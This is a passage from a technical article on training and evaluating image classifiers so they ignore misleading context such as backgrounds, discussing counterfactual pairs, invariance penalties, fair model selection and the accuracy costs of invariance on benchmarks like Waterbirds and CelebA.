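| ResNet-18 | 73.5% | 58.4% | 15.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | 82.9% | 74.8% | 8.1 points |
| EfficientNetV2 | 83.7% | 73.6% | 10.1 points |

The smallest network lost the most, but EfficientNetV2 lost more than ResNet-50 despite being slightly more accurate on ordinary images. Accuracy on those images is therefore an unreliable guide to robustness. The losses also include any harm from the editing itself, because the comparison has no counterpart to Mixed-Same.

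Average accuracy can hide a failure on one group, as results on Spawrious show. Its test images pair dog breeds with backgrounds in combinations not seen in training. In Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, plain training scored 80.8% overall on the medium one-to-one test but only 34.5% on its worst group. If the four test groups are equally large, the other three averaged about 96%, so most of the errors were on a single breed.

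Hard ImageNet (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) covers 15 ImageNet classes, including snorkels and howler monkeys, for which context is unusually informative. The object fills 14% of the picture on average. The main test is to hide the object and count how often the classifier still names it. Random guessing among the 15 classes would name it about 7% of the time.

| Test image | Plain training | CR-CE |
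|---|---|---|
| Object visible | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Object greyed out along its outline | 82.4% | 50.1% |
| Grey box over the object | 79.4% | 45.8% |
| Object tiled over | 77.1% | 47.0% |

With plain training, hiding the object hardly changes how often the network names it. The object's outline can't explain this, because a grey box hides the outline too and lowers the rate by only 3 more points. CR-CE, the loss that suppresses context patches, lowers the rate a great deal, but the network still names the missing object in almost half the images. A high rate does not mean that the classifier errs when the object is present. It matters most where people will also use the classifier on empty scenes.

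A second Hard ImageNet measure, relative foreground sensitivity, compares the accuracy lost when random noise is added to the object with the accuracy lost when it is added to the context. Positive values mean that noise on the object lowers accuracy more. At the lower of two noise levels, plain training scored −0.21 and CR-CE scored +0.10.

### Keeping something out of training

A test that uses the same editing tool and the same backgrounds as training mostly measures how well the classifier has learned those edits. Setpal and Liu suspect this happened with their copy-paste results, which were strong only on Waterbirds-100, where the test images also contain pasted birds.

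A developer can keep three things out of training and save them for testing, the first of which is a type of edit. If the training pairs have pasted backgrounds, the test could use an image generator to change the scenery, remove the object or alter the light. Teney and colleagues did something similar for questions about pictures. Their training edits masked the regions that people had looked at, so for an extra test set called "focused", they masked everything else. This should make the questions easier, but a model that depends on surrounding context will do worse.

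Gradient supervision had larger effects on the focused test than on the standard one. Its gain with the stronger model rose from 0.8 points to 2.0, and its drop with the weaker model grew from 0.3 points to 2.3. A developer who saw only the standard results could have dismissed that drop as noise.

Backgrounds need to be held out too, and they need to be split before anyone makes composites. Otherwise, two crops of the same lake may end up in both the training and test sets. All edited versions of one bird should likewise stay in the same set, or the classifier may memorize the bird. For a classifier trained on lakes and forests, new photographs of lakes and forests are an easy test. Holding out a whole type of scene, such as snow or city streets, is a better check on whether it has learned to ignore scenery in general.

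Finally, the test needs real, unedited photographs of objects in unusual places, such as gulls in car parks. These are slow to collect, and they may be hard to classify for other reasons, such as the bird being far away or half hidden. For a fair comparison, they should be matched with ordinary photographs of the same species in which the bird is similarly large and visible. Where the images come from fixed cameras, holding out whole sites tests the same thing with less effort, as in the camera-trap data that Chang and colleagues used.

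### Choosing a model without seeing the answers

Every project produces many candidate classifiers, one for each combination of penalty weight, learning rate and stopping point. Choosing among them is probably the most common source of inflated results. The table shows how much the choice can matter in the two-cue example, with the model's accuracy on three sets of images for four penalty weights.

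| λ | Images like the training set | Each bird equally often in both habitats | Birds in the other habitat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 56% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 73% | 48% |
| 1 | 87% | 84% | 79% |
| 10 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

A developer who validates on images like the training set will choose λ = 0.1 and get a classifier that is wrong on half the birds outside their usual habitat. With balanced validation images, the choice will be λ = 10, which beats λ = 1 by a fraction of a point. The candidates are the same in both cases, but validating on balanced images uses more information about the shift, so a fair comparison of methods has to give each of them the same information.

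The most obvious mistake is to select models on the test set. According to Teney and colleagues, most methods tested on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images whose usual answers differ between training and test, used the test split to select models, a practice they call "extremely unsanitary". A model that answers the yes/no questions at random, or always gives the same answer, can score above 62% on them. The run with the best test score may therefore have scored well because of a bug or a lucky seed. The same caution applies to their own result, because gradient supervision raised yes/no accuracy from 61.3% to 64.5%, which is close to what a constant answer can achieve.

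Teney and colleagues instead set aside 8,000 questions from the training set for validation. This assumes no knowledge of the shift, but gradient supervision lowered accuracy on those questions from 63.3% to 62.4%, so someone choosing by that figure alone would have rejected the method that did better on the test.

Researchers can also use knowledge of a test when they design a method. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed to perform well on its particular test set. It calls this a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

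Surner and colleagues tuned their method for ColoredMNIST over 100 trials on a validation set taken from the colour-reversed test data. No image was in both the validation set and the final test set, but the validation images still revealed the direction and strength of the reversal, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not know. The settings matter a lot, as average accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 68.9% across nine combinations of two settings. Surner and colleagues took the baseline figures from the original papers, so not all the baselines had been tuned with the same access to the shift.

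For all but one method, Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by ordinary validation accuracy, which requires no knowledge of the shift. However, they tuned the other settings partly by worst-group accuracy, and on a single random seed. For Spawrious, they tuned on the easy one-to-one task and reused the settings on the other five. The results on those five are therefore a more realistic test than the result on the first, though a method that needed different settings on the harder tasks would look worse than it is.

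| Choice of model | What the developer must know about the shift |
|---|---|
| VQA-CP, selection on the test split | Everything, including the test answers |
| ColoredMNIST, tuning on part of the reversed data | Its direction and strength, with labelled examples |
| Waterbirds, tuning on worst-group validation accuracy | Which context matters, with labelled examples from the groups |
| Ordinary validation accuracy alone | Nothing |

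A developer who knows which context to ignore, but not how it will shift, can use held-out pairs to choose a model. Among the candidates whose disagreement rate on those pairs is below a limit, the developer takes the one with the highest ordinary validation accuracy. In the two-cue example, a limit of 10% selects λ = 1, where the rate is 9%, and a limit of 5% selects λ = 10, where it is 1%. Neither choice requires a photograph of a bird in the wrong habitat. The pairs used to choose the model can't be reused for the final test.

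### Averages, seeds and intervals

Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weighted them by their share of the training data, which suits an application where the training mix will continue. Roder and Schweighofer use plain test accuracy because their training and test groups differ. Setpal and Liu's plainly trained network averages about 70% on the Waterbirds-100 test images, half of which show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The average rises to about 99% when the groups are weighted by their share of the training data, which has no such images.

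Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem but is noisier. With 642 test images in a group and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points either way. Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. If a classifier is right 90% of the time in each of four groups, and each group has 100 test images, the lowest of the four scores will average about 87%.

Results vary with the random seed used in training, and a larger test set can't remove that variation. On the CelebA portraits, Surner and colleagues' method averaged 74.7% worst-group accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the mean, about 69% to 80%, includes the 70.6% of Learning from Failure, an earlier method that theirs appears to beat. With that spread, roughly one run in six would fall below 67%, which matters because a developer deploys the model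 from a single run.

Three runs give a much wider confidence interval than people tend to assume. Setpal and Liu report 73.3% for CR-CE in the other habitat, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs, so the interval for the mean is about 11 points either way. CR-CE is still clearly better than plain training, but these results don't justify ranking it above Causal Feature Alignment, a competing method that scored 72.7%.

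Setpal and Liu's table of full Spawrious results almost certainly contains a copying error. Four one-to-one scores for Causal Feature Alignment match the many-to-many scores for plain training to the second decimal, and so do their standard deviations. The one-to-one results for Causal Feature Alignment are unusable until someone checks them against the original runs.

### A test protocol

The limits in these steps depend on what a mistake would cost, so the developer should fix them before training.

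1. Write down which context the classifier should ignore, then lock away the final test images, including the unusual photographs. If anyone later uses them to choose a model, stop and collect a new set.
2. Choose the model on separate validation images and pairs, and record what that choice assumed about the shift. Stop if it relied on labelled examples of a shift that would be unknown in real use.
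3. Measure accuracy for every group on natural images. Stop if the lower end of the interval for any group is below the limit, however good the average is. A group with too few images to judge also counts as a failure.
4. Measure the disagreement rate on new pairs with the kind of edit used in training. Stop if the upper end of its interval is above the limit. With no disagreements in 300 pairs, that upper end is about 1%.
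5. Repeat this with the held-out edit and the held-out backgrounds, and include pairs in which the new background is of the same type as the old one. Stop if disagreement is much higher than in step 4, unless the same-type pairs show that the editing itself is to blame. In that case, repair the edits and test again.
6. Remove the objects. If the classifier will meet empty scenes in use, stop if it still names the missing object with confidence.
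7. Test on the real photographs in unusual settings and on their matched ordinary ones. Stop if accuracy drops by more than the limit, even if every test on edited images went well.
8. Train again with at least five seeds, and run steps 3 to 7 on the exact network that will go into use. Stop if that network fails any step. If it passes but several of the others fail, treat the pass as luck and go back to training.

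## What invariance costs in accuracy on natural images

A classifier that ignores the background doesn't use a cue that predicts the correct label for most of its training photographs. Its accuracy on similar photographs may fall, so a developer has to decide whether protection against a change of context is worth the loss. The two-cue example shows how that decision depends on the images the classifier will be used on.

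### The break-even point in the two-cue example

The model's output is again w_c·c + w_b·b, from the bird cue c and the background b, which agrees with the label in 90% of training images. Suppose that in use it agrees in a share p of them. The averages of b·y and b·c are then both 2p − 1, and the average squared error is

2w_c² + w_b² − 2w_c + 1 − 2(2p − 1)·w_b·(1 − w_c)

With the weights already worked out for each λ, this becomes a straight line in p.

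| Training | Error | p = 90%, as in training | p = 50% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1.822 − 1.730p | 0.265 | 0.957 | 1.65 |
| λ = 1 | 0.601 − 0.183p | 0.437 | 0.510 | 0.583 |
| Full invariance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting 1.822 − 1.730p equal to 0.5 gives p = 0.764, so plain training beats full invariance only when the background agrees with the label in more than about 76% of images. The plain model can therefore be the worse choice even when the background is still correlated with the label. The model with λ = 1 beats full invariance when agreement is above 55% and beats plain training when it is below 79%.

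Suppose a developer does not know p, but knows that the agreement in use will be either 90% or 10%. Of the three models, plain training has the lowest expected error only if the developer thinks the probability of 90% agreement is at least 86%. λ = 1 is best if that probability is between 57% and 86%, and full invariance is best below 57%.

Measuring classification accuracy instead of squared error shifts the break-even point to 82%. It also shows that a mild penalty can improve accuracy on images like the training set, where accuracy is 91% at λ = 0, 93% at λ = 0.1 and 84% with full invariance. The most accurate classifier for those images would give the background 1.10 times the weight of the bird. Plain training with squared error gives it 2.22 times the weight, and λ = 0.1 happens to lower the ratio to 1.05. With unlimited data, training with cross-entropy would reach the best ratio without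 a penalty, so the gain at λ = 0.1 is partly due to the use of squared error.

### Why invariance is best in the worst case

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant classifier also has the lowest worst-case loss across all settings that have the same causal structure and label proportions as the training data but may differ in how label and context are linked.

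The proof starts with images that show only a background. An invariant classifier can then do no better than give every image the same output. Any other classifier that beats this constant when waterbirds are mostly on water must gain on particular combinations, such as a waterbird on a lake. When the same lake appears with a landbird, the output that helped before is further from the truth than the constant, so the constant does better in a setting where such opposite combinations dominate. The same argument applies to each kind of bird evidence, with the best prediction from the bird alone in place of the constant, so a classifier that gains from the context under one correlation loses under the reverse.

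The result depends on several assumptions:

- The link is purely spurious, so the parts of the image that the context affects add nothing about the label once the context and the rest of the image are known.
- Every context in the training data occurs with at least two labels. Waterbirds meets this condition because of its 240 exceptions, but Waterbirds-100 does not.
- The share of each label stays fixed. If waterbirds become twice as common, the invariant classifier may need adjusting too.
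- Either the label causes the image, or the image causes the label and the link comes from selection alone or from a common cause alone. With a common cause, its effect on the label must also simply add to that of the image.

Veitch and colleagues give a counterexample for the case where the link is not purely spurious. Suppose a feature appears only if both the label and the context are present, just as a swimming bird leaves a wake only if it is a waterbird on water. Moving the bird to land removes the wake, so a classifier invariant to habitat has to ignore it. But in this simplified world a wake proves that the bird is a waterbird, so invariance discards evidence that would help in every setting.

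### When the worst case is the wrong target

The worst case allows the link between habitat and species to reverse completely, which may be impossible in a given application. Suppose a survey team knows that agreement between the two will never fall below 70%. In the two-cue example, the weights with the lowest worst-case error are now 0.457 on the bird and 0.217 on the background. Their error is 0.457 at 70% agreement and 0.362 at 90%. Full invariance has an error of 0.5 at every level, so moderate use of the background is better throughout the range the team expects.

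A developer may also care more about average performance across many places than about performance in the worst one. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. They assume that new camera sites come from the same broad population as the training sites and are not chosen to be difficult. Some background features, such as savanna or forest, then also help to identify animals at new sites.

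Monitoring also matters, because a team that checks labelled samples every month can replace a classifier soon after the link weakens, whereas a phone app may run unchecked for years. The worst case deserves more weight if the errors would fall mainly on one group of people, since an average would hide the harm to that group, or if someone could choose images to fool the classifier.

### Losses on CelebA

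In the CelebA task, the classifier has to tell blond hair from dark without relying on gender. Surner and colleagues used a method called Invariance Pair Guidance to train on portraits paired with gender-edited versions. The method had much higher worst-group accuracy than plain training but lower average accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 94.9% | 47.8% |
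| Invariance Pair Guidance | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| JTT | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DKT | 94.6% | 92.3% |

JTT trains a network twice, giving more weight the second time to images that the first network got wrong. DKT, a method from 2025, uses group labels to transfer statistics between groups inside the network, which creates counterfactual features instead of edited photographs. DKT lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 44.5 points, while Invariance Pair Guidance lowered average accuracy by 4.1 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 26.9. A 4.1-point loss is therefore avoidable on this task, although DKT had the advantage of a group label for every image.

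The comparison is rough because Surner and colleagues took all figures but their own from the original publications. Their network also used a class-weighted loss, which presumably gives extra weight to the rarer blond class. Such weighting can lower average accuracy by itself, and they used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training. Training without the pairs, but with the same class weights and stopping rule, would show how much of the 4.1 points comes from the pairs.

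Average accuracy doesn't show how many people the change affects. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. If they are the worst group and equally rare in the test set, their gain of 26.9 points adds only 0.2 points to the average. Accuracy for everyone else must then have fallen by about 4.4 points on average. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, but a developer should report both the gain and the loss.

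The same method raised average accuracy on Waterbirds-100 from 69.3% to 89.5%. Half of those test birds stand in the other habitat, so ignoring the background raises the average and can hide a loss on birds in their usual habitat. In Setpal and Liu's experiments, CR-CE lowered accuracy on birds in their usual habitat by about 4 points and copy-paste augmentation lowered it by less than 3, though both raised accuracy in the other habitat by far more. A loss does not always occur, since scores on the original COCO images rose slightly with gradient supervision.

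### Losses on ImageNet

Sauer and Geiger trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of real ImageNet photographs and generated images that combine the shape, texture and background of different classes. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. The share of images with the true class among the network's five best guesses fell from 92.9% to 91.7%.

They also ran the background tests on ImageNet-9, where the new background suits the object's class in Mixed-Same and is random in Mixed-Rand.

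| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet and generated images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |
| Mixed-Rand images only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 points |

Training on the generated images cut the BG-Gap by 4 points, which is more than half. Only 1.2 of those points came from better accuracy on random backgrounds, and the other 2.8 came from worse accuracy on suitable ones. For someone who expects random backgrounds, the benefit is therefore 1.2 points, which makes the 1.4-point drop on the original images seem harder to justify.

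Training only on Mixed-Rand images almost closed the gap but gave the lowest accuracy in every column. Sauer and Geiger suggest that the smaller training set may explain the low accuracy. Loss of useful background cannot explain the low accuracy on Mixed-Rand, where the background carries no useful information.

Better generated images might reduce the loss of accuracy. Sauer and Geiger say that theirs were not good enough to improve ImageNet accuracy, and raising the share of generated images above half lengthened training without helping. On small images of digits, which were easier to generate, the gain in accuracy was much larger relative to the loss. In one dataset, the colours of the digit and the background were both tied to the label. Adding generated images lowered accuracy from 100% to 97.4% on images with the same pattern, and raised it from 10.3% to 89.0% on images with random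 colours.

### A cue can help even if it adds no information

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that when a model has more features than training examples, removing a cue can lower its accuracy even if the rest of the image determines the label.

In their smallest example, the label is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious cue is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training point has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this point exactly, and they assume training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

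Without the cue, the model learns a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With the cue, it learns a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. Since s = z₁ + αz₂, its prediction is 2z₁ + αz₂. The correct weight on z₂ is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, the model that uses the cue is closer to the correct value, because the cue contains information about z₂, which never varied in training.

Removing a spurious feature affects groups unequally because the hint it gives can be right for one feature and wrong for another. Khani and Liang tested this on CelebA with 1,000 labelled portraits. A small network predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, with or without an input indicating whether they were wearing earrings. The last column shows results for a remedy called robust self-training.

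| Group | Share of test images | Told about earrings | Not told | Not told, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the attribute lowered average accuracy by only 1 point, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points for people with both lipstick and earrings and raised it by 26 points for people with only earrings.

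In self-training, the network given the earrings attribute first labels 50,000 unlabelled portraits. A new network without that attribute then trains on these labels and the 1,000 original ones. This recovered 0.7 of the lost point and kept nearly all the gain in the earrings-only group. It could work less well with photographs whose backgrounds mislead the first network, because the second network would learn to repeat the first one's errors.

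The experiment supplied the earrings attribute as an extra input alongside the photograph, so it did not quite test image edits. The network without this input could still detect earrings in the photograph. Removing them from the picture might have a larger effect.

Khani and Liang also found that removing one cue can increase reliance on another. When they removed information about hair colour but kept the earrings attribute, the lipstick network became more sensitive to earrings. Its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.7% when measured using whichever earrings setting was less favourable for each person. A developer who trains a bird classifier to ignore lakes should therefore check whether it now depends more on the sky.

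### Finding the cause of a loss

Accuracy on natural images can fall because the classifier no longer uses helpful context, because the edits are flawed, or because the penalty makes training harder. These causes need different remedies. For example, neither extra training nor better editing recovers accuracy lost by ignoring helpful context.

Four training runs on the same photographs separate most of the possibilities:

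1. Train plainly, with no pairs.
2. Add the penalty, but pair each photograph with a copy that the editor has processed without changing the context.
3. Replace those copies with the real edits, at the same λ.
4. Repeat the run with real edits, but start λ near zero, raise it slowly and train for twice as long.

Each network then needs testing on ordinary photographs and on images whose background is unrelated to the label.

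| Cause of the loss | What the runs should show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Useful context given up | Real edits lower accuracy where the background suits the label, but not where it is unrelated | Give the context back, or vary less of it |
| Flawed edits | Accuracy also falls where the background is unrelated. If unchanged copies cause a fall too, the tool itself does damage | Discard poor pairs or change the editor |
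| A penalty that hinders learning | The classification loss on the training photographs stays high, and slower training recovers much of the accuracy | Lower λ, or raise it later |
| Too little data | The loss shrinks as the number of labelled photographs grows | Collect more, or use self-training |

In Khani and Liang's experiments with pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between models that used the spurious cue and models trained with it removed narrowed as the training set grew.

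Adding the context back to the model's output also directly tests for the first cause. In the two-cue example, the fully invariant model outputs 0.5c. Multiplying that output by four, then adding 2.2 for water or subtracting 2.2 for land, gives the correct log-odds of "waterbird" when the habitat agrees with the label in 90% of images. This correction raises accuracy on such a dataset from 84% to 93%, so the missing context caused all of the loss. If the same correction recovers only a little of a real classifier's lost accuracy, the loss has another cause.

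Flawed edits, which produce pairs showing different birds of the same class, increase error both on images like the training set and on images where the background agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so there is no trade-off between the two. At λ = 1, the squared errors are 0.513 and 0.820 with these pairs, compared with 0.437 and 0.583 with clean pairs. Part of the difference comes from smaller outputs, which do not change the predicted class, but accuracy in the other habitat also falls, from 79% to 67%.

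Ignoring useful context probably explains little of the 4.1-point drop in accuracy on CelebA. DKT's accuracy on its worst group is within about 2 points of its average, so it cannot depend much on gender, but its average accuracy barely fell. Surner and colleagues attribute their drop to flaws in their edited portraits, though their class weights may also have contributed. Only a controlled comparison could show how much each contributed.

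### Tuning the penalty and the disagreement threshold

The simplest way to reduce the loss in accuracy is to enforce invariance less strongly. A developer can plot ordinary accuracy against accuracy in unusual contexts for several values of λ and choose the point that suits the expected mix of images. In the two-cue example, plain training (λ = 0) has a higher error than full invariance at 10% agreement, and raising λ to 1 removes 93% of that excess. At 90% agreement, where full invariance is less accurate than plain training, λ = 1 incurs 73% of the loss.

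Surner and colleagues control how strongly their method enforces invariance by setting a threshold for the disagreement rate at which it starts to hold back the ordinary classification update. They recommend a loose threshold of about 50% for CelebA, so that imperfect image pairs do not stop the network from learning about hair.

The evidence for that advice is weak. Across nine combinations of threshold and update size, worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 68.4% to 74.5%, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points over ten runs. Their main result of 74.7% used a threshold of 0.1%, which is strict, since a single disagreement in a batch of 128 pairs is already 0.8%. These tests also compare only worst-group accuracy, so they do not show whether a looser threshold protects average accuracy.

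Using fewer but better pairs looks more promising. With only 40 pairs, their method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 67.5%, achieving almost three-quarters of the improvement it made with 1,208 pairs. A developer can inspect 40 pairs in minutes and reject every doubtful edit.

### Keeping shape, texture and background in separate heads

Sauer and Geiger's classifier can still use some background information. Its main network feeds three output layers, or heads. Each head learns to predict which class supplied one feature of a generated image: its shape, texture or background. The classifier averages the three heads' log-probabilities to make its final prediction.

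The heads learned different preferences. On images that combine one class's shape with another's texture, shape preference was 21% with plain training, 55% for the shape head and 17% for the texture head. A developer could keep the background head for a survey of familiar sites and drop it elsewhere, without retraining the main network. But the average of all three heads still depends on background, so a low BG-Gap for one head is little evidence that the combined prediction ignores background.

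### Varying only the context that misleads

In photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, the exact arrangement of trees identifies the camera but doesn't help classify animals at a new site. The type of habitat still helps there, since elephants, for example, do not live in Guatemalan forests. Gao and colleagues therefore paste each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that also recorded its species, which changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat.

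They compared it with pasting onto any background, using iWildCam photographs from 243 training cameras. The score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species, then averages over species.

| Training | Cameras seen in training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No pasting | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Backgrounds where the species occurs | 50.2 | 36.5 |

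Full randomisation raised the score at new cameras, but preserving habitat raised it more and also improved the score at familiar cameras. The benefit was smaller for a large pretrained CLIP model, where selective pasting raised the score from 43.5 to 45.5 at new cameras and from 55.6 to 56.6 at familiar ones.

A linear model explains why complete invariance has a lasting cost. Let V be the part of the label's variance that useful context accounts for, and let γ² be the variance of the context between sites divided by its variance within a site. A model that ignores all context has an expected excess error of

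V · γ² / (1 + γ²)

compared with the best possible model. At γ² = 10, the value in Gao and colleagues' simulations, this is 91% of V. The number of training sites does not appear in the formula, so more cameras cannot reduce the loss. If the pasting randomises only the misleading features, the excess error approaches zero as the number of sites grows.

Plain training also loses accuracy when there are few sites. With D sites and k context features, where k is larger than D, its excess error is at least (1 − D/k) times the expression above. For 101 sites and 505 features, that is at least 80% of the excess error from complete invariance. In the simulations with few examples, complete invariance did better than plain training when there were few sites and worse when there were many.

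Selective pasting would fail on Waterbirds-100 because waterbirds there occur only on water, so pasting them only onto backgrounds where they already occur would leave the shortcut in place. The method suits contexts that will stay linked to the label. It also needs enough sites per species, since a species recorded by only one camera gets no new backgrounds.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

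Fine-tuning can weaken a pretrained network's ability to handle unusual contexts. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) uses edited images to limit this loss. The method masks parts of training images or fills them with other content. During fine-tuning, the network learns the new task from the unedited images and learns to match the original pretrained network's features on the edited ones.

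The edited image doesn't need a label, which matters because a mask may cover the bird's bill or the whole bird. A consistency penalty would train the classifier to give the same answer with and without the bill. Here the target is whatever the pretrained network computes from the masked image, so the features can change when the mask covers something important.

Staying close to the pretrained network protects only the robustness that network already has. CLIP did far better on Spawrious than on Waterbirds, so staying close to it makes more sense for Spawrious. Before choosing this method, a developer should run the pretrained network on the disagreement and group tests. If it fails them, the fine-tuned network needs edits that teach it something new.
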